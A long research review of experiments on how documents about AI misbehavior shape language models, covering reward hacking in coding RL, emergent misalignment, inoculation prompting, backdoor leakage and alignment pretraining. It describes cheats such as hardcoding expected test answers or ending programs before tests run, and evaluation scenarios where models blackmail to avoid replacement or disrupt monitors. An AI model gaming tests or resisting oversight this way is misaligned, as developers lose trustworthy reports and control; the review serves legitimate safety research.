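Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute generated the roughly 70,000 documents for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The documents describe three ways to make the tests for a coding problem report success when the program is wrong. For the labeled version, the note's researcher had a small language model add warnings at the start and end of the documents.

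One copy of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on the plain documents and another on the labeled ones, with no ordinary text mixed into either set. A third copy, trained on neither set, served as the baseline. All three then went through reinforcement learning on coding problems, with two runs per group.

The tests for the 103 problems contain off-by-one errors, so a correct program can fail them. The prompt was to write correct solutions that pass the tests, using at most five sentences of reasoning, and it contained no hint about cheating. The researcher trained on 93 problems and measured hacking on the other 10. An answer counted as a hack if its code passed more of the flawed tests than of the original, correct ones.

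### Knowledge of the hacks

Before the reinforcement learning, the researcher asked the models general questions about reward hacking and searched the answers for words specific to the hacks described in the documents. Both document-trained models mentioned the hacks far more often than the untouched model. When Golechha and colleagues ran this test on other models trained on the plain documents, 25% to 30% of the answers mentioned the hacks, compared with 0% to 7% for models not trained on the documents.

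The labels therefore did not keep the content out of the model. The test measures exposure to the topic, not whether the model believed the labels, because a keyword search can't distinguish "this trick works" from "some articles falsely claim that this trick works". Asking the model directly whether each trick works, and also whether it fails, would have come closer to measuring belief.

Disbelief might not have mattered much here anyway, because a working exploit still works when a notice labels its description false, and a model that has stored the description can try the method. This differs from learning a false capital city, where a model that also learns the claim is false has nothing left to act on.

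### Propensity to cheat

During reinforcement learning, hacking rose in both document-trained groups but not in the baseline. The rates varied between runs, and the researcher judged the two groups to be similarly prone to hacking.

However, the models mostly used a simpler cheat than the ones in the documents: they wrote the expected test answers into the code instead of computing them. The documents may have given them the general idea that tests can be cheated, and training then led them to the easiest way. But this cheat requires no knowledge from the documents, so something else about document training could also explain the rise.

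One possible reason the baseline model did not cheat is that it was still learning to answer at all. In the runs, it tended to reason at length and spent most of its training learning the answer format and the five-sentence limit. The document-trained models kept to the limit better from the start, for reasons the researcher could not identify. The researcher suggests giving every group a short round of instruction training before the reinforcement learning, a step that Golechha and colleagues included.

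The scoring rule is another weakness. An exploit that makes every test pass would presumably pass both the flawed and the correct tests, so the rule might not flag it. The researcher also read the transcripts and found the stored answers that way, but the hacking rates may leave out the kind of cheating that the documents taught.

The plain documents do not have a consistent effect either. Golechha and colleagues found that, without hints in the prompt, models trained on these documents cheated very rarely before reinforcement learning, while the original models never did. After reinforcement learning, both Olmo models had learned to cheat in both runs, but neither GPT-OSS model had.

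The transcripts suggest that models trained on the plain documents tended to reason as if they were solving the problem, then stored the answers and excused this in the code's comments. Models trained on the labeled documents more often wrote in their reasoning that they were in training and only had to pass the tests. If this difference held up, labels might make cheating easier to catch, but the note gives only selected examples and no counts.

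### Broader misconduct

The researcher also tested for emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful conduct that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behavior. The score averages six tests, including open-ended questions about power and a scenario in which the model can frame a colleague for its own benefit. The table shows the scores before reinforcement learning, and higher scores are worse.

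| Training documents | Seed 42 | Seed 123 |
|---|---|---|
| None (one measurement) | 0.023 | |
| Plain, about reward hacking | 0.062 | 0.142 |
| Labeled, about reward hacking | 0.147 | 0.073 |

The labeled models average 0.110 and the plain ones 0.102. The two scores within each group differ by 0.080 and 0.074, which gives a standard deviation between runs of about 0.055. With two runs per group, the standard error of the difference between the averages is also about 0.055, much larger than the observed difference of 0.008. A 95% confidence interval, using the multiplier of 4.3 that so few runs require, extends from about −0.23 to +0.24. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether the labels eliminated the misconduct or tripled it. Detecting a difference of 0.05 at two standard errors would take about ten runs per group.

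More answers per model would not have solved this. Four of the six tests used 50 answers each, and the others used 200 and 840. Even if the rate on every test were 50%, where random variation is greatest, variation in the answers would give the score a standard error of only about 0.024. The differences between seeds are too large for that to be a likely explanation, so the training runs probably produced different models.

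The researcher checked the label format with two models trained on labeled documents about Ed Sheeran and the rebranding of X. The models scored 0.043 and 0.032.

This control is more informative than the comparison between labeled and plain text. All four models trained on reward-hacking documents scored higher than the two trained on unrelated documents and the one with no added training. If all seven scores came from the same distribution, those four would take the top four places one time in 35. The comparison was chosen after the results were in, which weakens the evidence, but it is still decent evidence that training on documents about reward hacking raises the score with or without a label.

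The control is weaker evidence about the label itself. Its scores are 0.01 to 0.02 above the untouched model's, and six more bad answers in one of the 50-answer tests would raise the score by 0.02. The researcher also did not train on plain documents about Ed Sheeran or X, so the results can't separate a small effect of the format from the general effect of training on documents.

Some of the reported misconduct may also come from grading errors. Golechha and colleagues found that the original graders for these tests sometimes counted confused or evasive answers as misaligned. They replaced the graders with a stricter one and dropped two tests that the note kept, one about the model's goals and one about an offer to copy the model's weights elsewhere. Even with the stricter grader, they found that documents alone raised misconduct in two of their four models, the larger Olmo and the larger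 GPT-OSS.

After reinforcement learning, the note found little misconduct and no clear connection between how much a model cheated and how badly it behaved elsewhere.

### Content without its condition

A 2026 forum post argues that negation neglect is one case of a more general problem. It discusses two other training situations in which content comes with a condition meant to limit it.

In inoculation prompting, a developer who has to train on data containing bad behavior adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the behavior, then removes the instruction once the model is in use. The aim is for the model to connect the behavior with the instruction and not show it otherwise. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on cheating solutions to coding problems and told it in each prompt to write code that works only on the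 given test case. When tested without that instruction, the model cheated less than one trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts.

The other is a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a password that makes a model behave in a certain way. Backdoors can leak, meaning the model shows the behavior without the trigger.

According to the post, a false label, an inoculation prompt and a trigger all change how the model should interpret the training text. When one of these fails, the model learns the content without the condition attached to it and behaves as if it had trained on the text alone.

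Some of the best support for this comes from tests in which the condition reappears in a different form. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that together match Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". A model trained without the instruction said it was Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format of the training questions. Inoculation worked in nine of ten runs, but those nine models gave that answer nearly every time when the prompt included the instruction. They also gave it at substantial rates when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. As with the models that overlook "not" in a question, the instruction's words influenced these models more than its meaning did.

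### Why inoculation usually works and labels usually don't

The post's author points out a difficulty with the argument. If the two methods face the same problem, they should fail about equally often, but inoculation usually works and false labels usually don't. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, for example, a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models. According to the post, Mayne and colleagues' result lies in between, since a notice that a conversation showed how an assistant should not behave reduced misconduct, but by less than training on good conversations did.

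Part of the answer may be how well the condition predicts the text that follows. Suppose a model gives a token in a cheating solution a probability of 0.02 under an ordinary prompt and 0.60 when the prompt asks for the cheat. The loss on that token falls from 3.91 to 0.51. Training raises the model's score for the token in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so the push falls from 0.98 to 0.40. Because the instruction already makes the cheat much more likely, the weights need to change less.

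Labeling an article as false doesn't help the model predict its words, since they are the same whether the story is true or false. The model has to store the claim in its weights, but nothing in the training text requires it to store the claim as false.

Several results fit this explanation. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code only if they described the unwanted behavior. A similar prompt that left it out did not work. They also taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish, and the prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated it against learning Spanish almost as well as an explicit instruction did. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well.

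Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the behavior before training were better at preventing it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models misbehaved more under trigger prompts when the training text had a higher initial loss.

The explanation also predicts that inoculation will fail when a prompt can't produce the behavior. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a model to answer in French written in a cipher it did not know. Inoculation prompting failed to keep the model from learning the cipher. It also failed with hate speech, which the model refused to write on request. A new skill is like a new false fact in that asking for it does not make it easier for the model to predict.

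Riché and colleagues then replaced the prompt with a small add-on to the model's weights, trained only on the unwanted behavior. They kept this add-on fixed while a second one learned from the mixed data, then removed the first. This suppressed the behavior in all three settings where prompts had failed, although the add-on contained no statement about what was permitted or false. A random add-on of the same size had no such effect. The suppression seems to depend on something already supplying the behavior during training, which a "false" label does not do.

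There are exceptions. In Wichers and colleagues' experiment with a Qwen model that had no instruction training, none of the prompts drew out any cheating, yet training with any of them reduced cheating. Slocum and colleagues' longer notices, which summarized exactly what was false, should have made the articles easier to predict, but they didn't stop the model from learning plausible claims. This may be because the summary repeats the claim and the model trains on the summary too. A researcher could test this by leaving the notice in the text but excluding it from the loss.

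Researchers also test the two methods differently. They usually judge a false label by whether the model believes the claim, and inoculation by whether a behavior spreads. When Tan and colleagues inoculated models against being "malicious", the models still learned to write the insecure code they had trained on but stayed well behaved in general, so the prompt had only limited how far the training spread. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports a similar gap for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users' mistakes. There, the model must reject the false claim and give the right answer, and inoculation rarely achieved that.

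The labels in the research note might look less like a failure if judged in the same way. They did not stop the model from learning the hacks, but inoculation might not have either. Two seeds are too few to show whether the labels limited the spread to other misconduct, which is the comparable question.

Inoculation's success rate also depends partly on how researchers test it. They usually put one fixed sentence in every training prompt and leave it out of the test, so a model can tie everything it learns to that sentence, whatever the sentence means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about honey, sometimes suppressed unwanted behavior too. When they used thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, the unwanted behavior often came back. False-label documents lose the advantage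 of a fixed sentence if their warnings vary as much as their articles. Most of these experiments used a single training run per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Inoculation does not always work. When Golechha and colleagues tried it during reinforcement learning with one Olmo model, the inoculated runs had the highest rates of misconduct on two tests.

If the analogy holds, remedies for one method might help the other. The post suggests adding examples with neither the instruction nor the bad behavior, as researchers commonly do when they train backdoors. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) also argues for changing the usual method, because when every example carries the same prompt, the training data does not show when each trait should appear. For false labels, the equivalent would be to mix labeled false documents with unlabeled true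 ones on the same subject. The model would still need some text whose next words depend on the label, such as a question after each article asking whether its claim is true.

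## Changing what pretraining says about AI

The models in the reward-hacking experiments had all been pretrained on internet text that included discussion of AI misbehavior, so even a model given none of the researchers' documents already knew about the topic. A topic-only arm could therefore show only the effect of additional exposure. A researcher who wants a model with little exposure has to control the pretraining data, which means training a new model from scratch for each version of the data.

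In early 2026, Tice and colleagues varied the text about AI in the training data of four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each costing about $35,000 to train. The unfiltered model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The filtered model trained on the same amount, but without most of the text about AI. The bad-example and good-example models trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly or well.

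### A model with little exposure to the topic

The filter used word lists to drop every document containing a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also dropped documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "kills" or "manipulates". The researchers designed the lists to catch all 230 examples of hostile-machine text in a set they had labeled by hand, while removing less than 10% of the data. They then repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the total size the same.

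The filtered model therefore serves as a kind of off-topic arm for the whole of pretraining. Subtracting its results from the unfiltered model's gives the effect of all the text about AI in the training data. On the main questions, the unfiltered model chose misbehavior 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set, the rates were 40% and 22%.

The filter also removed text that did not depict bad AI, such as a news report on a public hearing about military uses of AI, and "neural networks" was among the terms that triggered it most often. The filtered model therefore probably knows less about AI of any kind. On personality questions addressed to "an AI system", its answers were closer to random, which the researchers attribute to a poor understanding of how such a system should behave. Its general ability was about the same as the unfiltered model's. After post-training, it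 averaged 48% on seven ability benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model.

To measure what denials and condemnations contribute, a researcher would train one model without the denials and another without the affirmations. This would require a filter that classifies each document by its stance, which a word list can't do.

Filtering could also do harm that these questions don't measure. In a forum discussion of the study, one commenter argued that a model with no background on reward hacking might hack less often at first, but that if later training led it to hack anyway, it would have less context for understanding the behavior and might become more broadly misaligned. A member of the team replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering.

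### Documents in which an AI makes a choice

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario in which an AI has two courses of action. In one question, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly keep it loyal to the AI's own values. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 came from a textbook.

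For each article question, other models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar scenario chooses well and about 2,800 in which it chooses badly. The documents took the form of research papers, news stories, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. The researchers generated no documents for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect extends to new scenarios.

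The good examples are contrary portrayals, but they also name the bad behavior. The writing model was told to explain why the AI acted as it did and why it would not take the other action. In one textbook chapter, an AI finds a security gap that would let it keep its access after losing its permissions. The AI reports the gap and, according to the chapter, "does not pursue any form of covert persistence". Another section lists the reasons against exploiting the gap. These documents combine a description of good conduct, a clause denial and an argument, so the experiment can't show which of the three affected the model.

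The bad examples used the same instructions with the two actions swapped. They describe misconduct and explain why the AI would not behave honestly. The two sets therefore match well in topic and structure but less well in attitude, because some of the bad examples are written as warnings. One, a chapter called "A Cautionary Case Study", disclaims any endorsement of deception. Such examples affirm that an AI misbehaves while disapproving of the misbehavior.

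The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned option, before and after post-training. The synthetic documents covered scenarios similar to those in the "matching" questions, and the "new" questions come from the textbook.

| Training data | Matching, before | New, before | Matching, after | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
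| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Unfiltered, good examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Filtered, good examples throughout | 4 | 4 | 16 | 13 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples in a final extra stage | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |

Before post-training, the good examples lowered the rate on matching questions from 45% to 9%, a fall of 2.1 nats in log-odds. Bad examples mixed in throughout training raised the log-odds on those questions by only 0.2 nats and had no effect on new questions. A ceiling effect can't explain the difference, because a rate of 45% has plenty of room to rise.

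The filtered model with good examples comes closest to testing whether denial backfires by introducing the topic. It was trained on little else about AI, and its added documents discussed deception, self-preservation and power-seeking at length. If exposure to the topic raised the rate whatever the text said, this model should have had a higher rate than the filtered model without the documents, but its rate was 4% and the other model's was 31%.

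Timing also matters. Bad examples raised the rate to 67% when added only in midtraining and to 74% when added only in a short stage after it, both with less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. These late documents also affected new questions. Finetuning studies add all their documents at the end, so they may find larger effects than the same text would have if spread through pretraining.

Tice and colleagues trained each model once, so their standard errors reflect variation across eight question formats, not across training runs. The finding about good examples is still fairly secure, because all six models that received them, with or without filtering and at three different stages, scored between 1% and 9%. The 51% figure for bad examples is less secure, because that model's misalignment rate dropped sharply early in midtraining even though the share of bad examples in its data had not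 changed. The researchers could not explain the drop.

The team rewrote public-domain fiction to include a kind AI, such as a loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn, and added these stories to filtered data. The stories, which didn't include the dilemmas, lowered misalignment far less than the scenario documents did. This may be because a model needs to see the bad option named and rejected. But most of the text in a novel is about plot and scenery, and the scenario documents were much more like the test questions. Either could also explain the difference, and this comparison can't separate the explanations.

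### What a choice between two options measures

Each question to a pretrained model starts by telling the model that it is an AI, then describes the scenario, lists two options and stops where the answer letter should go. The letter the model gives reflects what it predicts will come next. Tice and colleagues describe the test as measuring how the model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave.

Matching questions come close to testing propositional knowledge. The model has trained on thousands of documents about what an AI did in nearly the same situation, and is then asked what an AI would do. The drop to 6% on new questions shows that the model learned something broader, but this could still be a general belief that AIs choose well.

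The test also lists the bad option, which gives every model, including the filtered one, the idea of misbehaving. The filtered model with good examples chose that option at a low rate, which shows that naming misconduct did not make the model prefer it when offered. The test does not show whether the model would be more likely to come up with it unprompted.

The wording of the options could also matter. In many of the published questions, the aligned option mentions a downside with a phrase such as "even though this might delay deployment", while the misaligned option includes an excuse beginning with "since". Documents about AIs that accept downsides on principle might teach a model to favor the first kind of sentence. Some of the answer key is also debatable. In one question, an AI counts as misaligned if it follows an instruction to keep its system prompt secret from a suspicious user.

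The team checked the questions with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions therefore distinguish aligned from misaligned conduct, but the check also shows how much an answer depends on which character the model is predicting.

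### Post-training changes the order

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised finetuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference tuning. Its safety examples were mostly about refusing harmful requests, not about deception or power-seeking by the AI.

Before this training, the model with bad examples throughout had the highest rate of the four main models on matching questions, at 51%. Afterward it had the second lowest, at 27%, compared with 31% for the filtered model and 35% for the unfiltered model. The good-example model still had the lowest rate, although it rose from 9% to 13%. This order held under all four system prompts the researchers tried, and on new questions.

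Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which sees plenty of bad behavior early in training represents it more distinctly, so later training can suppress it more easily. If they are right, pretraining on text that says AIs misbehave could lead to better behavior, provided that training against misbehavior follows. A researcher who tested only the pretrained models would have concluded the opposite.

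That benefit did not appear when the bad examples were added late. After post-training, those models still chose misbehavior 45% and 46% of the time, well above the unfiltered model's rate. In an earlier release of the study, a model given bad examples only in midtraining also stayed worse than the unfiltered one after post-training. Each condition had a single run, so the gaps of about four points among the unfiltered, filtered and bad-example models may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger gap between the good-example model and the rest.

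### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether these effects would survive the kind of training that modern reasoning models receive. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good examples (about 340 million tokens) and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, using only the documents that Tice and colleagues had released. A third copy, the baseline, skipped this stage.

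All three copies then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the effect of the documents. After training, the three models scored similarly on tests of science knowledge and programming.

On the multiple-choice questions from the earlier study, the good-example model was the most aligned, followed by the baseline and then the bad-example model, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in that study, especially on the textbook questions, and all three models scored much higher than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

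In the next seven evaluations, the model responded to a message or scenario without using tools. In one, it continued real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, that tend to draw out deception, and another model checked its reasoning for signs of deception. In another, the model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Both document-trained models did at least as well as the baseline on all seven evaluations, and the good and bad examples had similar effects on five. The good-example model did better on the blackmail test, and the bad-example model did better on difficult questions about human well-being.

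The last group of tests had the models act as agents, taking a series of actions. Some measured covert rule-breaking. Others used impossible coding problems, such as one demanding a running time that no program could achieve. A model can pass the tests for such a problem only by cheating, so these problems measure reward hacking much more directly than multiple-choice questions do. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three models did not differ significantly. The good-example model scored best on two tests, one of them about falsifying logs, and worst on another about checking long documents.

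The documents therefore changed the models' answers to a questionnaire but had no detectable average effect on their behavior as agents. The researchers acknowledge that 340 million tokens may not be enough, so the effect might have been too small to measure. The good examples were also prose descriptions of fictional AIs, and such descriptions are harder for a model to apply to a long task than to a question with two written answers.

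One of the dataset's creators made a similar point in a forum reply. The creator noted that the good examples had helped on some of the agent tests they targeted most directly. The team had built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, the reply added. The creator agreed that most of the effect in conversation probably came from making alignment concepts more prominent to the model rather than from teaching it that AIs behave well.

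### What a neutral arm would add

OpenAI also proposed that both sets of documents make alignment more salient, which would explain why stories about blackmailing AIs and stories about honest AIs both improved conduct on the blackmail test. The researchers suggest that a model for which failures are salient might also learn good conduct faster from reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues suspected something similar in their tests of grader beliefs.

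The three arms can't establish this, because the baseline trained on 340 million fewer tokens than the other two, none of its added text was synthetic, and it had less exposure to the topic. Any of these differences might explain the gap between it and the two document-trained models.

A control arm trained on 340 million tokens of unrelated synthetic documents would show how much of the gap comes from document training alone. A second control could use text about AI that avoids ethical questions. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) has such a corpus, made of stories about an AI at work. The instructions for the writing model excluded moral dilemmas, safety incidents and AI ethics. If a model trained on such stories also improved, the subject of AI would be enough to explain the result, without any content about alignment.

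The most informative addition would be a topic-only arm whose documents describe the same dilemmas and both options but leave out the AI's choice. If salience is the cause, a model trained on them should do about as well on the conversational tests as the good-example and bad-example models. If it stays near the baseline, then training on examples of an AI making a choice matters, even when the choice is bad.

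These documents would be hard to write, since a discussion of whether an AI should blackmail an engineer tends to imply that it should not. Some of the bad examples already condemn the conduct they portray, so they may have improved the model's conduct through disapproval rather than salience. A researcher could check by training one model on the bad examples that criticize the AI and another on those that only describe what it does.

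A neutral arm would not address another of OpenAI's worries. Documents about AIs under test might make a model better at recognizing tests, so that it behaves well only when it is being tested. A neutral discussion of the same tests could have the same effect. To rule this out, the researchers would have to check the models' reasoning for signs that they recognize a test, or observe how they behave in ordinary use.

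### Follow-up experiments

Geodesic Research, which ran the original study, has since written that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" given the post-training that production models receive. It is moving from full pretraining runs to midtraining on larger open models, including one with 120 billion parameters.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), working with the first author of OpenAI's paper, tried documents that affirm misconduct in one setting and deny it elsewhere. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary to stand for a special research mode. The documents showed AIs giving dangerous advice or acting maliciously in this mode, and explained that the same AIs behave well outside it. They then finetuned the model on harmful advice, with a prompt saying it was in the special mode, and tested it without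 that prompt.

The model gave harmful advice on 21% of the test questions, compared with 49% for a model that had the same finetuning and prompts but not the documents. Its rate of broader misconduct was 17%, compared with 41%. Unlike most models trained on documents labeled as false, it had therefore learned something about where the described behavior belonged. This may be because the mode helps to predict what the AI in the document does next, while a label saying the document is false usually does not.

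The result did not carry over reliably to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling those from the harmful finetuning brought some of the misconduct back. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, worked at least as well.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model on documents about Claude's constitution, the principles that describe its intended character. This improved its behavior on agent tests outside the training data, and the improvement remained after later reinforcement learning. These documents concerned the model's own character, whereas those in OpenAI's test described the choices of invented AIs, which may be one reason the results differed.

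In an experiment with trading-ship dispatchers, Baines and colleagues found that later training can easily undo such an effect. They trained a model on documents about the charter, then finetuned it on 8,192 examples where the charter and profit favored the same choice. The model followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the finetuning examples with ones that favored profit, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions of the model still described and endorsed the charter about equally often.

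## Later training as a test of hidden propensity

Later training can undo what documents taught a model, as it did with the trading-ship dispatchers, but it can also reveal a propensity that earlier tests missed. Suppose two models each delete failing tests in 1% of tasks, and only one has trained on documents about deletion. A developer then puts both through reinforcement learning that happens to reward deletion. If one model starts deleting tests regularly after 50 steps and the other after 200, the documents left a difference that the equal rates didn't show. The models might also reach that point equally fast but differ in what else changes. For example, only one might start lying to users.

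Hu and colleagues saw a hidden difference reappear in this way when they put their finetuned models into an environment that accepted cheating. Other researchers have since designed experiments around this idea.

### How quickly a model learns

Imran and colleagues measured learning speed with an invented chatbot called Axolotl, which answers in words that begin with vowels. Most text contains some of these words, so a model can be trained toward the behavior in small steps. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing Axolotl, along with similar sets about two other chatbots. None of this text included example replies from the chatbots. The control was GPT-4o that had not been trained on the descriptions.

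The researchers then finetuned both models for seven rounds, using 50 example answers per round. In the first round, 30% to 40% of the words in each answer began with a vowel, and the share rose by ten points per round until it passed 90%. The examples never mentioned Axolotl. After each round, the researchers asked the models 100 questions and counted the words in their answers that began with a vowel. The model trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50% after four rounds, while the control needed all seven.

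The researchers think the model worked out from the examples that it was supposed to be Axolotl, but the evidence is mixed. When asked its name, the model said "Axolotl" more often after the first two rounds, but then less and less often, even as its answers became more like Axolotl's. They suggest it may have been forgetting the earlier training. GPT-4o mini showed no significant benefit from the descriptions, and they ran the seven rounds for only one chatbot.

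The control also had no document training. The descriptions were all about the same length and shortened the model's answers, and the researchers don't know how this affected the results. An arm trained on off-topic documents would have helped.

Learning speed is a noisy measure in reinforcement learning too. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on coding problems with loopholes. It records when reward hacking began in each run, defined as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheated. Models that cheated more before training sometimes reached that point later than models that cheated less.

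In one study, eight training recipes were each run with ten seeds, and the ten runs were repeatedly split into two groups of five. The median onset in one group differed from the median in the other by 24% on average. A researcher comparing five runs with documents to five without could therefore expect a gap of about that size even if the documents had no effect. Onset also came earlier when training began with easy problems or sampled more answers per problem, so the runs with and without documents need the same order of problems and the same number of answers per problem.

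A faster start may also reflect know-how rather than inclination, since a model can try a cheat it has read about even if the text condemned it. Khalifa (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that when as little as 1% of the examples in earlier finetuning showed cheating, the behavior resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. Those examples demonstrated cheating, and text that only describes or denies it might have a weaker effect.

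### How far the new habit spreads

The other comparison is how much emergent misalignment the later training produces. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. On a set of unrelated questions, the finetuned model gave misaligned answers, such as advising a user to hire a hitman, 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate for finetuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

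Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not only the code it writes. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version does misbehave if the test prompts resemble the training prompts, so the request had limited the misbehavior but not removed it.

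If a stated purpose in the prompt can limit the spread, training documents might supply that purpose in advance. Jose and Stastny tested this with about 56,000 synthetic documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find and repair faulty tests. One is written as a magazine article from 2035 about how the industry came to welcome AIs that look for loopholes. The documents contradict the link between reward hacking and bad character that the model probably learned in pretraining, but they do not deny a behavior.

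The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary web text, then gave it eleven tests of belief, many adapted from Slocum and colleagues. The trained model expressed the new view significantly more often than the original model did when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged. It also judged its own cheating answers more favorably.

The models then went through reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt described two ways to cheat, by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every answer. Jose and Stastny then scored each model on ten measures of misconduct. Eight came from conversations that another model staged and graded. In the ninth, called Monitor Disruption,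 the model could use blackmail to prevent a system that detects misalignment from being introduced. In the tenth, it could frame a colleague for a violation.

All four runs with documents scored higher than any of the five without them, which would rarely happen by chance, and the documents made results worse on all ten measures. Inoculation prompting kept the score of models without the documents close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. It also worked in models with the documents, although one of the two prompts did not work reliably.

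Jose and Stastny also report the scores without Monitor Disruption. These scores separate the effects of the documents from those of the reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |

The two models differed by 0.033 before reinforcement learning and by 0.134 after it. Testing only before it would have shown two models that behaved much alike, though one spoke well of reward hacking. When the loopholes were closed, reinforcement learning raised the model with documents to only 0.334, so most of its increase came from learning to cheat.

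The difference in misconduct did not come from a longer period of cheating. The models with documents learned to cheat sooner, after 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run, but once all of a model's answers earn the same reward, training has nothing left to reinforce. Misconduct stayed flat after that point.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the documents caused the harm. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment even while arguing against it. The magazine article, for instance, opens with a reminder that reward hacking once looked like a warning. A topic-only arm would show whether any large set of documents about reward hacking has this effect.

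The documents may also have excused a different act, since the published examples praise AIs that report loopholes to their developers, whereas the model earned its reward by using one. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific cheats might have worked better. They tested one model and one environment, with far less text than a developer might use to teach a model its principles.

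### New associations and old ones

Jose and Stastny's explanation is that documents can add an association more easily than they can override one. To test whether documents can add one, they wrote about 19,000 in which AIs that reward hack also tend toward consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. Llama had no strong association between the two, since learning to cheat did not by itself make its ethical answers noticeably more consequentialist.

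After training on the documents and then learning to cheat, the model gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Neither step alone had this effect. Li and colleagues' cheese experiment fits the same pattern, because nothing in pretraining links cheese preferences to views of America.

This control shows that documents can steer what a model learns later, so the main experiment's failure doesn't mean the method never works. It is weaker evidence about why the main experiment failed, because the two sets of documents differ in subject and size as well as in whether they oppose an existing association. The distinction between opposing an association and creating one is also blurry, as Jose and Stastny point out, since the documents meant to break the link between hacking and misalignment were also meant to create one between hacking and helpfulness.

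These experiments did not include a denial, so this account's prediction for one is an inference. Suppose the documents say that assistants that delete failing tests do not deceive their users, but the model already associates the two behaviors. The model would probably learn to repeat the denial and pass the belief tests. If later training rewarded deleting tests, it would still become more deceptive. The increase might even be larger than without the documents, because each denial mentions deletion and deception together.

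If the model did not already associate the two subjects, the denial would have nothing to override, but it might create the association it denies. Researchers could test this by rewriting the consequentialism documents to say that reward hackers are *no* more consequentialist than other models. If learning to cheat then made the model more consequentialist, it would have learned the association despite the denial. A topic-only set would show how much of the increase came from simply discussing the two subjects together.

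### Misconduct before any reinforcement learning

On Monitor Disruption, the documents alone raised the rate of misconduct from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why, but they suggest that the model itself may take a negative view of the belief it has acquired. They also note that critics have called this kind of blackmail scenario unrealistic. The other nine measures barely moved. Because each measure counts for a tenth of the total, this one added about 0.09 to the overall score before the model had learned to cheat. Without this measure, the cheating models with and without documents still differ significantly (p = 0.016).

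To check whether the documents had made up too much of the training data, Jose and Stastny repeated the document training with 90% and 99% ordinary text instead of 50%. The overall score rose slightly, and Monitor Disruption accounted for most of the excess every time. They conclude that the misconduct may come with the belief itself.

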